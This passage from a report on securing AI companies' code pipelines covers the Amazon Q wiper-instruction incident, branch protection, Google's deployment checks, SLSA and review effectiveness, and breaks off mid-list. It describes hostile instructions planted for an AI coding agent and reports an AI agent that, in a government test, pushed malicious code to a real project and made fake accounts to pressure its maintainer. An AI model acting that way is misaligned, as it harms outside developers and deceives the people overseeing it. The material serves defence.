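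Intermittent faults are much harder to diagnose. If a job fails at random about once every 48 hours, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*t*/48). A six-hour re-run will therefore finish cleanly 88% of the time with the fault still present. The team would need 144 clean hours to reduce that chance to 5%. An insider who knows about the test can also avoid tampering with it, so a small group should run it on machines that the rest of the team cannot access.

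Repeating a run that took weeks may be too expensive, but the team can restart from the last good checkpoint and repeat only the stretch where the trouble began. The team needs a visible symptom to find that stretch, and a hidden behaviour planted in a model may not produce one.

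## Amazon Q: hostile code merged into an AI coding assistant

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its AI coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, that contained instructions to wipe the user's computer. The assistant is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code and can run commands on the user's machine. Its repository is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. According to Amazon's bulletins, a stranger used a pull request to steal a login, then wrote to the repository without anyone's approval. Early commentary had instead described the incident as Amazon merging the stranger's pull request.

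### How an outsider got write access

When someone opens a pull request, many projects automatically build and test the proposed version so reviewers know whether it works. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, did this with its build service, CodeBuild. CodeBuild logged in to GitHub with a token, a string of characters that works as a password for a program.

Building a pull request runs code that its author wrote. In a bulletin of 25 July, AWS (2025) explained that a pull request could contain code that read the token from the build machine's memory. The build started automatically, without a reviewer's approval. The attacker obtained the token for two repositories, one of which held the Amazon Q extension.

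CodeBuild needed the token to fetch code and set up automated builds, but it could also be used to change the code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped" without listing its permissions. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, asked what those permissions were. He had also been unable to find the pull request that extracted the token, and asked to see it.

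Its date is uncertain. The person who claimed responsibility put it at the end of June, according to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, while SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives 13 July. Both sources date the release to 17 July. Zenity Labs quotes the hacker's account more closely, and in that account the hostile code went in on 13 July.

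### From the repository to users

According to Adversa AI, which draws on Bargury's reconstruction, the attacker committed the wiping instructions at 20:10 UTC on Sunday, 13 July. They went into a file that an account resembling a colleague's had added, apparently innocently, less than an hour earlier. At 20:30 a second commit changed the packaging script, which assembles the extension for release, so that it would fetch the hostile file.

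Bargury told The Stack that this split meant the instructions never had to appear in the main version. The attacker also used an account called aws-toolkit-automation, which normally did routine work, and copied the details of a harmless commit, so anyone skimming the history would have seen little out of place.

AWS released version 1.84.0, which contained the malicious code, on 17 July. According to the AWS bulletin, the release process included the code automatically. A signed build record alone would not have exposed the problem, because Amazon's pipeline built the package from Amazon's own repository. CyberInsider reports that version 1.85.0 replaced it on 19 July, at least 48 hours later.

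SC Media reported more than 964,000 installations of the extension, and CyberInsider reported over 950,000. Both totals cover all versions. AWS did not say in its bulletin how many people received version 1.84.0.

### Why it reportedly did no damage

The hostile text told an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources, as quoted in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The added code was supposed to pass this text to Amazon Q's command-line tool, which would carry out the deletions. A scanner for known malware might have found nothing because the destructive instructions were written in English.

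AWS says a syntax error kept the code from executing, but *CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, says the code ran on users' machines. The vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reconciles the two accounts. The code started whenever the extension did, but the error prevented a successful call to the command-line tool, so the agent never received its instructions.

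The error may have been deliberate. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, the hacker said the code could not wipe a machine. The hacker's stated aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". Wiz calls the error a typo. Either way, the attacker's code failed because of its own error, not because of any Amazon control.

Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, doubted that Amazon could know that no customer had been harmed. The instructions told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the computer it was running on, which Amazon could not inspect. This is a fair objection to any claim based on an absence of complaints. It is weaker against claims based on the syntax error, which outsiders could examine in a copy of version 1.84.0. AWS published that version's hash, which helps administrators identify the bad package.

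### Who noticed, and what Amazon changed

In two accounts of the incident, the first warning came from outside Amazon. An earlier version of the bulletin, quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), says that security researchers reported a possible way to make unapproved changes and that AWS then found the commit through forensic analysis. AWS thanked a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Quinn's newsletter, Last Week in AWS, says Amazon learned of the problem from a reporter's questions.

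AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and withdrew 1.84.0. It published its first bulletin on 23 July, which by CyberInsider's dates was four days after the new version came out. Quinn complained that the company had withdrawn 1.84.0 without telling anyone.

AWS also made it harder for code in a build to read the machine's memory. It warned that this code can still access anything the build environment can, and advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically.

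The repair was incomplete. In August 2025 Wiz's researchers got past a faulty filter meant to limit builds to trusted users, and found that the new memory protection did not cover one process. They gained administrator rights over AWS's JavaScript toolkit, which Wiz estimates is present in 66% of cloud environments. They stopped there and told AWS, which corrected the filter within 48 hours. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) lists four repositories with the faulty filter. AWS audited its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the fault.

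CodeBuild now has a setting that requires approval before an outsider's pull request can start a build. Wiz considers such gates the most robust remedy. They keep untrusted code away from the token, while memory protection is meant to hide the token from code already running beside it.

### Protected branches and named owners

A repository's administrators can protect the branch that holds the main version of a project with rules that the hosting platform enforces. The most important option described in GitHub's *About protected branches* requires every change to go through a pull request with a set number of approvals from people who have write access. Another option cancels those approvals if the pull request changes, and OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends switching it on. A looser option requires only that someone other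 than the last person to change the pull request approves the latest version. GitHub offers this as a compromise for large pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends the stricter rule where hijacking is a worry.

Administrators can also name owners for particular files, who must then approve any change to them. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* describes such rules for specific paths in a repository. In an AI product, the files that most obviously need owners are the system prompt, the message filters, the build and packaging scripts, and the list of owners itself. Amazon's packaging script was a small file that few people had reason to read, but a named owner would have had to look at the 20:30 commit.

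But the rule does not help if the account can bypass pull requests, and by default GitHub's branch rules do not apply to administrators. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that strong branch protection, required signatures or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. Branch protection would probably have stopped an attacker whose token could only write code. An attacker whose token had administrator rights could have switched the protection off, so the token's permissions matter more than the branch rules.

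Some of the defaults are also weaker than they sound. GitHub treats a skipped test as a passed one. Anyone with write access can report a test result, unless the project specifies which program must report it. If a reviewer who asked for changes is away, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless the project has restricted that power. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) also describes a fix for a fault in the platform that had allowed merges into a protected branch without an approved pull request.

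### Events worth an alert

Because the rules have exemptions, a separate program should check what actually reached the main version. For each new commit, it can:

1. Find the pull request that brought the commit in, and raise an alert if there is none.
2. Compare the merged files with the files that the reviewers approved, using hashes.
3. Remove any approval from the author, or from an account that the author controls, and count what is left.
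4. Check in the log of rule changes that the normal rules applied at the moment of the merge.

Bargury's account suggests that the attacker pushed the second commit at Amazon directly. If so, the commit would have failed the first check more than three days before the release. The monitor would also have needed to cover the automation account, and teams often exempt such accounts because they make so many routine commits. A better rule is to list the files that each automated account normally changes and raise an alert when it changes any other file.

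| Event | Innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Merge without approval | Urgent repair during an outage | Hold the next release until someone reviews the change |
| Change after approval | The author corrected a small mistake | Cancel the approval and show reviewers what changed |
| Approval by an account the author controls | An engineer has two accounts, or runs a coding agent | Discount it and ask an independent person |
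| Administrator's override | The file's owner is on leave | A second administrator checks the reason and confirms that the rule is back on |
| Edit to the build pipeline | Routine upgrade of a tool | The named owner reviews it before the next build |
| Newly issued token | A new automated service | Confirm who asked for it, limit its permissions and set an expiry date |

Coding agents make the third event common. An engineer may tell an agent to write a change, then approve the pull request that the agent opens from its own account. The platform counts this as an independent review because the accounts differ, even though the same person requested and approved the change. The monitor can catch this only if it has a record of who instructed the agent.

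An alert for new tokens would have missed the Amazon attack because the attacker used an existing token. AWS advises customers to search their logs for unusual activity by the credentials they gave to CodeBuild. Committing code on a Sunday evening or inviting a new administrator falls outside a build service's function.

Alerts also have to reach someone with the power to stop a release. Amazon's release process would still have shipped 1.84.0 if an email alert about it had gone unread. Having a failed check block the release until someone clears it is safer. Blocking will sometimes delay a harmless change, so teams should reserve it for the main version and the files with named owners. Like other audit logs, the log of alerts belongs outside the repository.

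### Pressure on the person who approves

All of these checks assume that an approval reflects the reviewer's honest judgement. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examines a case in which an AI agent tried to manipulate that judgement. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes are accepted, to approve the code.

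The agent was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and wrongly concluded that the project, which was unrelated to the test, offered a way in. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a member of the public became suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

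Mythos 5 took actions affecting outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, but this rate is little evidence about ordinary use because the conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, adds that faulty instructions had ruled out the intended solution. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found similar results in models from other companies.

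The precedent is the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in most Linux systems. A contributor called Jia Tan spent over two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control.

GitHub counts approvals on a protected branch only from reviewers with write access, so fake accounts can only try to influence those reviewers, and many open-source projects have just one. Gooding points out in *UK Cyber Test* that an agent can now fake the signals maintainers rely on, including a contributor's history and favourable comments from other users. Maintainers would do better to give no weight to support from accounts they don't know, however many there are.

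Checks for shared IP addresses or similar wording will miss accounts that an agent has made distinct. *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* suggests watching for an unusual number of new identities supporting a single disputed request. This would also flag a popular bug fix that many real users want, so a flag should lead to closer review of the code rather than automatic refusal.

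Requiring proof of identity would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would also drive away volunteers with good reasons to stay anonymous, and a verified person can still have an agent communicate for them. It makes the most sense for the few people with write access. Code from everyone else can be reviewed as if it came from a stranger, however friendly the contributor is. A second maintainer, ideally with a different employer, gives the first someone to consult and makes it easier to say no. Reviewers miss some harmful changes even when nobody is pressing them, so a maintainer who feels hurried has good reason to wait.

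Companies that depend on a project cannot see what pressure its maintainer is under, but they can delay installing new releases. By CyberInsider's dates, a company that waited three days would have skipped Amazon Q 1.84.0. Urgent security fixes would need an exception to the delay, and an attacker could try to pass off a hostile release as an urgent fix.

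## Google: refusing to run code that was not reviewed

Amazon's release process shipped whatever its repository contained, and xAI's servers accepted prompts that nobody had reviewed. Google adds a check at the last step, when someone tries to start a program on its servers. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes this check as it worked in May 2024. A binary is a program in the form that machines run, and Borg is the system that assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Borg starts more than 4 billion containers a week, each a package that holds a program and the files it needs.

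Google designed the check mainly to guard against insiders. It is meant to prevent any employee acting alone from accessing or changing user data without authorisation, whether the employee is malicious, careless or the victim of a stolen login.

### From review to permission to run

Most of Google's source code is in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. The owners of the affected system must also agree. For imported open-source code, engineers check that the import is appropriate but often do not review every change that outside developers made.

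A build service, rather than an engineer's own computer, builds the released program. It runs in a locked-down environment, separate from the staff who request the build, and signs a provenance record of what it used.

Each service on Borg runs under its own identity and has a policy that sets out what may run under that identity. By default the policy has three conditions:

1. Google can trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
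2. The source came from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that someone reviewed it.
3. The settings supplied at deployment went through the same review as code.

The policy is itself a file under review, so an engineer cannot loosen it alone.

When someone submits a job to Borg, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. The check applies even when the person is authorized to deploy the service. If the job passes, the controller issues the credentials the program needs to prove its identity to other services, including those that hold user data. At least once a day, another process compares running jobs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any job that no longer complies.

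Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy, and Google grants exceptions to other services in rare cases.

### What a provenance record contains

Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, in *Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Google engineers, recommend the following fields. The examples are invented.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hash of the finished program | 7c1e... |
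| Source | Name of the repository and the exact commit | Main repository, message filter, commit 52ab... |
| Dependencies | Libraries, compiler and other tools, with their hashes | Text library, 90d3... |
| Command | The instruction that started the build, with its options | Build the message filter, no extra options |
| Environment | Anything else needed to repeat the build | Type of processor |
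| Time and version | When the build ran, and the format of the record | 3 March, format 2 |
| Signature | Proof that the build service issued the record | Signed with the build service's key |

The source needs a name, so that the checking software can confirm the code came from the right repository, and a hash, which identifies the version. The command matters because compilers, which turn source code into programs, often accept options that replace parts of the code. An engineer could use these options to completely change what the program does without changing the reviewed source.

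The signing key needs protection from the build itself. Engineers write the build steps, and a malicious step could steal the key, much as the attacker in the Amazon case took a token from a build machine's memory. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that a separate trusted program start the build in a closed environment and sign the record afterwards. Ideally this program also fetches all the inputs, so the list of dependencies is accurate.

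Google first stored the records in a database and looked them up by the program's hash. This caused trouble because many builds include an empty file in their output, and all empty files have the same hash, so millions of records piled up under one entry. Searching them took far longer than the 100 milliseconds Google allowed for a check. If none passed, the engineer learned only that hundreds of thousands of records had failed. Spradlin and colleagues now advise attaching each record to the file it describes.

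### A reviewed change and an unreviewed one

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, work on a chatbot's message filter that runs under this system. Ana adds a rule to the filter. An owner of the filter approves the change, Ana merges it, and the build service produces the program and its record. When she deploys it, the checking software does three things:

1. It verifies that the build service signed the record.
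2. It computes the program's hash and compares it with the one in the record.
3. It compares the contents of the record with the policy.

Everything matches, so Borg starts the new filter.

Ben wants to switch the filter off for one customer without asking anyone. He is authorized to deploy the service, so checking only his identity would not stop him. He edits a private copy of the code and submits it to the build service. The build service accepts it, because engineers need test builds, and signs an accurate record that names Ben's private copy as the source.

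| What Ben tries | Signature | Hash | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy his program with its own record | Valid | Matches | Fails: nobody merged the source |
| Attach Ana's record to his program | Valid | Fails: Ana's program has a different hash | Not reached |
| Edit his record to name the main repository | Fails: the signature no longer fits | Not reached | Not reached |

Ben could run his program under an identity with a looser policy, but it would lack the credentials to stand in for the filter. He could change a setting instead of the code, but settings need review too. His remaining options are to persuade a colleague to approve the change or to declare an emergency.

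### Audit-only mode and the emergency override

Google began in audit-only mode, also called a dry run, in which the system allows every deployment and reports the ones that break the policy. This reveals mistakes in the policy before they can cause an outage. But Lees and Chuvakin write that operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects at Google now usually start with blocking, after a short trial of the rules. A company that stayed in audit-only mode would learn about Ben's program only after it had started.

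The check can also be unavailable when someone needs to deploy. Spradlin and colleagues say deployments must often be let through in that case, particularly when the system is new, because otherwise a fault in the check would stop everyone's work. The logs must then hold enough information to run the check later, which for Borg meant combining three separate logs.

The policy needs a deliberate override for emergencies, such as when a service fails at night and an engineer has a fix ready but nobody to review it. The engineer sets an emergency flag and gives a reason, and Borg starts the job. The system logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check also looks for jobs started this way.

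Ben could use the flag to switch off his filter, but two teams would receive a notice and a copy of what he ran. The override therefore lets unreviewed code run, but Google can still detect it and trace it to the person who ran it. That is reasonable for a filter that someone can switch back on, but less so for a program that copies user data or model weights, since the copying may finish before anyone reads the notice. Spradlin and colleagues want every override to raise an alarm and be audited promptly. They also want overrides to be rare, because auditors cannot pick out a malicious one among hundreds of routine ones. Google does not say in either account how often its engineers use the flag.

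### SLSA: the public version

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grew out of this practice. Soon after publishing it, Google gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The first draft of SLSA had a single set of four levels covering both source code and builds. Version 1.0, in 2023, covered only builds. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, brought source code back as a separate track and was still current in mid-2026 (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Current activities* lists two more tracks as drafts, one for the machines that run builds and one for imported libraries.

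Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it in the same track.

| Level | Main requirement | What an attacker can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record exists of how the package was made | Very little, because the record may be unsigned and is easy to forge. It mostly catches mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Change the package after the build without breaking the signature |
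| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Tamper with one build from another, or steal the key from inside a build |
| Source 1 | The code is in a version control system such as Git | Nothing yet, although every version now has a fixed identifier |
| Source 2 | History is continuous, with evidence of who changed what | Erase a commit, move a protected release tag, or record a change under a colleague's name |
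| Source 3 | The hosting platform enforces the organisation's own rules | Skip a required step, such as a test |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Add a change alone, or alter it after approval |

The right-hand column holds only if whoever installs the package checks the records, and only against attackers who cannot break into the platform. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a coding agent's approval does not count towards level 4. Under SLSA, if an administrator switches a rule off and on again, any commit that enters during the gap breaks the record of continuous enforcement, and the project has to start its claim again from a later commit.

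No build level would have stopped the hostile version of Amazon Q, because Amazon's own pipeline built it. Source level 4 might have stopped it if Amazon had applied that level without exempting the automation account that the attacker reportedly used.

SLSA lists three attacks on review that it does not address: two colleagues can collude, an author can disguise a harmful change, and a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. Its levels also do not cover a program's dependencies, so a build at level 3 can include a library that has no provenance record.

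### How many projects use it

Adoption of provenance records differs greatly between package registries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signed provenance on at least one release of 43% of sampled packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 40% on PyPI, the main Python registry. The samples favour packages with regular releases, so the shares across all packages are probably lower. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025) found that only two of about 1,200 Java packages on Maven had a SLSA record. For 39% of the packages, GitHub had already deleted the build details, which it keeps for 90 days in public repositories.

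The practice is rarer inside companies than these registries suggest. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) covers nine companies, whose average adoption score for delivering provenance was 0.08, where 1 is full adoption. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that many participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 were still unsure how to interpret SLSA's levels, and that many teams found it hard to check large numbers of records.

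A record can help stop an attack only if someone checks it, and the check is useful only if records are rarely missing. pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, has an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro examined npm packages that attackers had taken over and found that only 17.5% had any earlier evidence for the rule to compare. In a set of reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access that they could have got 15 of them past it by adding their own evidence. Google's system is stricter because it specifies the permitted source and build service in advance instead of relying on a package's earlier releases.

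### Extending the records to models

In April 2024 Google was introducing the same kind of signed record for its AI models. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the record for a training run should list the datasets, the training framework (the software that runs the training) and any earlier model whose weights the run started from. It should also cover people's ratings of the model's answers, because those ratings change the weights. A compressed copy of a model is a new product and needs its own record.

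The record ties the model to the machine account that trained it. Google planned to check all its models against the expected signing keys, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights unnoticed. If investigators later found that someone had tampered with a dataset or a training framework, they could also use the records to list every model that used it and decide which ones to retrain.

Collecting the information is difficult, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to do it. The software that loads data and saves checkpoints can log what it handles, but researchers may use other software. Storage logs cover every file that anyone opens, but they don't easily show which files went into which model. A closed environment can block any file that the researcher did not declare beforehand. This gives the most reliable record, but the company has to make everyone train inside it.

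The company also has to choose how much detail to record. If the record holds only a dataset's name, nobody can later tell whether the dataset included a particular document. Recording every document would solve this but require far more resources.

SLSA's higher build levels are hard to meet when training models. They require the software that writes the record to run where the person who started the training cannot influence it. But training takes a long time and depends on specialised chips, which makes it hard to isolate from the people who run it.

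Another way to check an ordinary software build is to repeat it. Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, relies on independent parties to rebuild its packages and compare the results bit by bit. Google does not need this for its own software because it trusts its build service, and it could trust a training service in the same way. But outsiders could not check the training service's record by repeating a training run, because training is not exactly repeatable.

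Even a perfect record shows only where a model came from. Suppose someone plants harmful documents on public web pages and a company trains a model on them. The build service will correctly record the dataset and its hash, and the model will pass every check in Ana's example. An engineer who reviews the training code would find nothing wrong, because the harmful material is in the data.

### The two-person rule in numbers

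Ben's remaining option is to find a colleague who will approve his change. Suppose that *n* colleagues have the power to approve it, that each would collude with probability *p*, and that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. One colleague refuses with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refuse with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If Ben can choose his reviewer and knows whom to ask, his chance of finding a willing one is:

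1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the system assigns a reviewer at random, his chance is just *p*, however many colleagues he has.

| Possible reviewers | Ben chooses, *p* = 0.1% | Ben chooses, *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| Any number, random assignment | 0.1% | 1.0% |

When authors can choose their reviewers, a rule that looks strong in a small team is weak in a large one. Limiting approval to a file's owners helps because it reduces *n*. Assigning one of those owners at random is better, and keeps the review with people who know the code. The system has to draw the reviewer after the change is final, and draw again whenever the author edits it. Otherwise Ben could keep withdrawing and resubmitting a harmless change until the system picked a friend, and then add the harmful lines.

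Requiring a second reviewer helps far more when the system picks both reviewers at random. With 100 colleagues and *p* at 1%, if Ben can choose his reviewers, needing two willing people instead of one lowers his chance of success only from 63% to 26%. If the system picks them, his chance falls from 1% to 0.01%.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because Ben does not know who is willing to help and has to ask. Suppose he approaches colleagues one by one, and each person who refuses reports him with probability *r*. In a large team, his chance of finding a willing colleague before anyone reports him is about *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)). If half of those who refuse would report him, his chance falls from 63% to 2%. An easy and safe way to report such approaches may protect a company more than another layer of approval.

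Independence is the weakest assumption. Colleagues share managers, grievances and friends, and one outsider may steal several accounts. In an extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a shared grievance makes all 100 colleagues willing to collude, and a 99% chance that none of them is. Each person still has a 1% chance of colluding, but a second random reviewer adds no protection, so Ben's chance stays at 1% instead of falling to 0.01%. AI reviewers that are copies of one model are close to this case, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others.

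The arithmetic also assumes that an honest reviewer always spots the harmful change, which is far from true.

### Do these controls slow research?

The automated check takes almost no time, but engineers lose time when they wait for a reviewer or when the system refuses something legitimate. Santos-Grueiro measured wrongful refusals by running pnpm's rule on the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. The rule blocked 16 of them, 14 because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Among recently updated packages, it blocked 7.6%. Most of the blocked releases were fixes to older versions, and no variant of the rule could distinguish such a recent fix from an attack.

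Spradlin and colleagues accept that faulty controls can hurt productivity or take a service down. They recommend introducing one control at a time and writing error messages that explain how to fix the problem. They say the more elaborate measures may not make sense for a small organisation with little risk from insiders.

Requiring code review is harder for research than for ordinary software because a researcher may change an experiment many times a day and discard most of the versions. Google says that human review before deployment does not suit the repeated revision of machine-learning code. It uses other controls for that work but does not describe them.

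One of its looser policies, under which a service requires only that its code be traceable, would suit such work. Researchers could run unreviewed code with hardly any delay. The build service would record the code and Google would keep the source, so an investigator could later see exactly what ran. Reviewers would then need to approve only what moves from research into the public product.

For a company that trains its own models, that last approval comes late. The sabotage alleged at ByteDance took place entirely within research, and a reviewer could not find such damage by reading a finished checkpoint. A sensible rule is to let researchers edit their own experiments freely but require a second person's approval for changes that affect other people's work, such as changes to shared training software, datasets and starting weights. These change much less often than experiments do, so reviewing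 them causes less delay.

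## How often code review catches a harmful change

A two-person rule guarantees only that someone other than the author had a chance to object. Experiments with planted flaws suggest that reviewers often notice nothing wrong. Reviewers also have far more code to read now that AI writes much of it, and companies have begun using AI to review code as well.

### Experiments with planted flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code that registers users on a website. The code contained two security flaws. It wrote a user's unencrypted password to a log whenever a certain error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old hash function that attackers can break. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

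Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, one found the password leak (3%) and seven found the use of MD5 (21%). Of another 41 who were told to look for security problems, 46% found the leak and 61% found the use of MD5. Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist, but did not do significantly better. Participants who missed a flaw often said that they were thinking about the code's structure or did not know enough about security. One assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment".

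*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) tested whether reviewers find familiar flaws more easily. The experiment gave each of 146 developers code with one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check what a user had entered. The familiar flaw was SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text. Of the 80 developers who received it, 65% found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the less familiar flaw, an unchecked quantity. The researchers then told those who had missed their flaw that the code was vulnerable. On a second look, 46% found the SQL injection, but only 13% found the unchecked quantity.

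A request for review should say what kind of harm to look for. Adding this warning takes almost no effort, but it helps much less when the reviewer is unfamiliar with that kind of flaw.

These percentages may not hold at work. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and people who maintain a system might do better. But real changes can run to thousands of lines. If two reviewers each have an independent 21% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is only 38%, and it is lower if both lack the same knowledge.

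### Accidental and deliberate flaws

The planted flaws in these experiments imitate honest mistakes. An attacker can choose a kind of flaw that reviewers rarely find, hide it in a large change, and try again if reviewers reject it. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would stop a careful attacker. Crude attacks, such as code that sends passwords to an unknown address, are easier to spot because they have no innocent explanation.

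The same line of code can be a mistake or an attack. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), participants said they could infer intent only from what a commit did, and some treat every commit as possibly malicious. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that practitioners knew of no reliable automated way to detect malicious commits and relied on human review instead. They considered a developer's reputation a useful signal, but honest newcomers have none, and the attacker behind the xz backdoor earned a good one with harmless commits.

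Reviewers do better to ask what a change would let someone do than whether its author seems honest. If a missing check would expose user data, reviewers should hold the change even if the author left the check out by accident. Investigators can consider intent later, when they can compare the change with the author's other commits.

### More code than people can read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

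Lines of code are a fair measure of how much there is to read, although they overstate productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges. An engineer who spent one hour a day on review in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to read the same share of the code at the same speed.

Public projects show a milder version of the same problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from about half to under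 30%. Fewer comments could also mean better code, so they are only indirect evidence of less attention.

Pull requests from agents received even less human review in another sample. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by agents, and 16% had some human review. Someone may have read a change without leaving a record, but an auditor could not verify that.

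Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in summer 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Asked how often authors could not explain their own changes, 49% said more often than before AI-assisted coding and 26% said less often.

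### What AI reviewers catch

OpenAI has an AI reviewer read every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that pull request authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI accepted that its AI reviewer would miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. According to OpenAI, engineers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found earlier AI reviewers too shallow or too noisy and ignored them.

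Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly every pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reported issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

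Counts of accepted comments and false alarms give little information about what a reviewer misses. To estimate that, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that AI review of every change would have caught about a third of them. The bugs had got past the existing checks, so catching a third is a real gain, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but 54% said that its comments missed important issues at least half the time.

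Older public tools did worse than OpenAI's. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted on 60% of valid comments from people, but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI, depending on the tool. OpenAI's tool may have done better because its models were better, or because engineers are more willing to follow their own company's tool.

Most of these figures concern ordinary bugs. In a 2026 benchmark, neither AI models nor people assisted by them reliably spotted sabotaged research code.

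*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes a separate system that Datadog built to look for malicious changes. It screens nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. A language model reads each change with information about its author, classifies it as harmless or malicious, and explains why. The system alerts security engineers to any change classified as malicious. An early version raised false alarms on more than 10% of changes, and six months of work reduced this to 0.03%.

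The system recognised every malicious commit in a collection of known attacks on npm packages. On a broader test set, Datadog reports a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes that the system flags and the share of harmless ones that it clears. The second share cannot exceed 100%, so the first must be at least 87%, and the system may have missed up to about one malicious change in eight. An attacker who studied the system could get more past it.

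### What makes a review impartial

A review is impartial if it meets four conditions:

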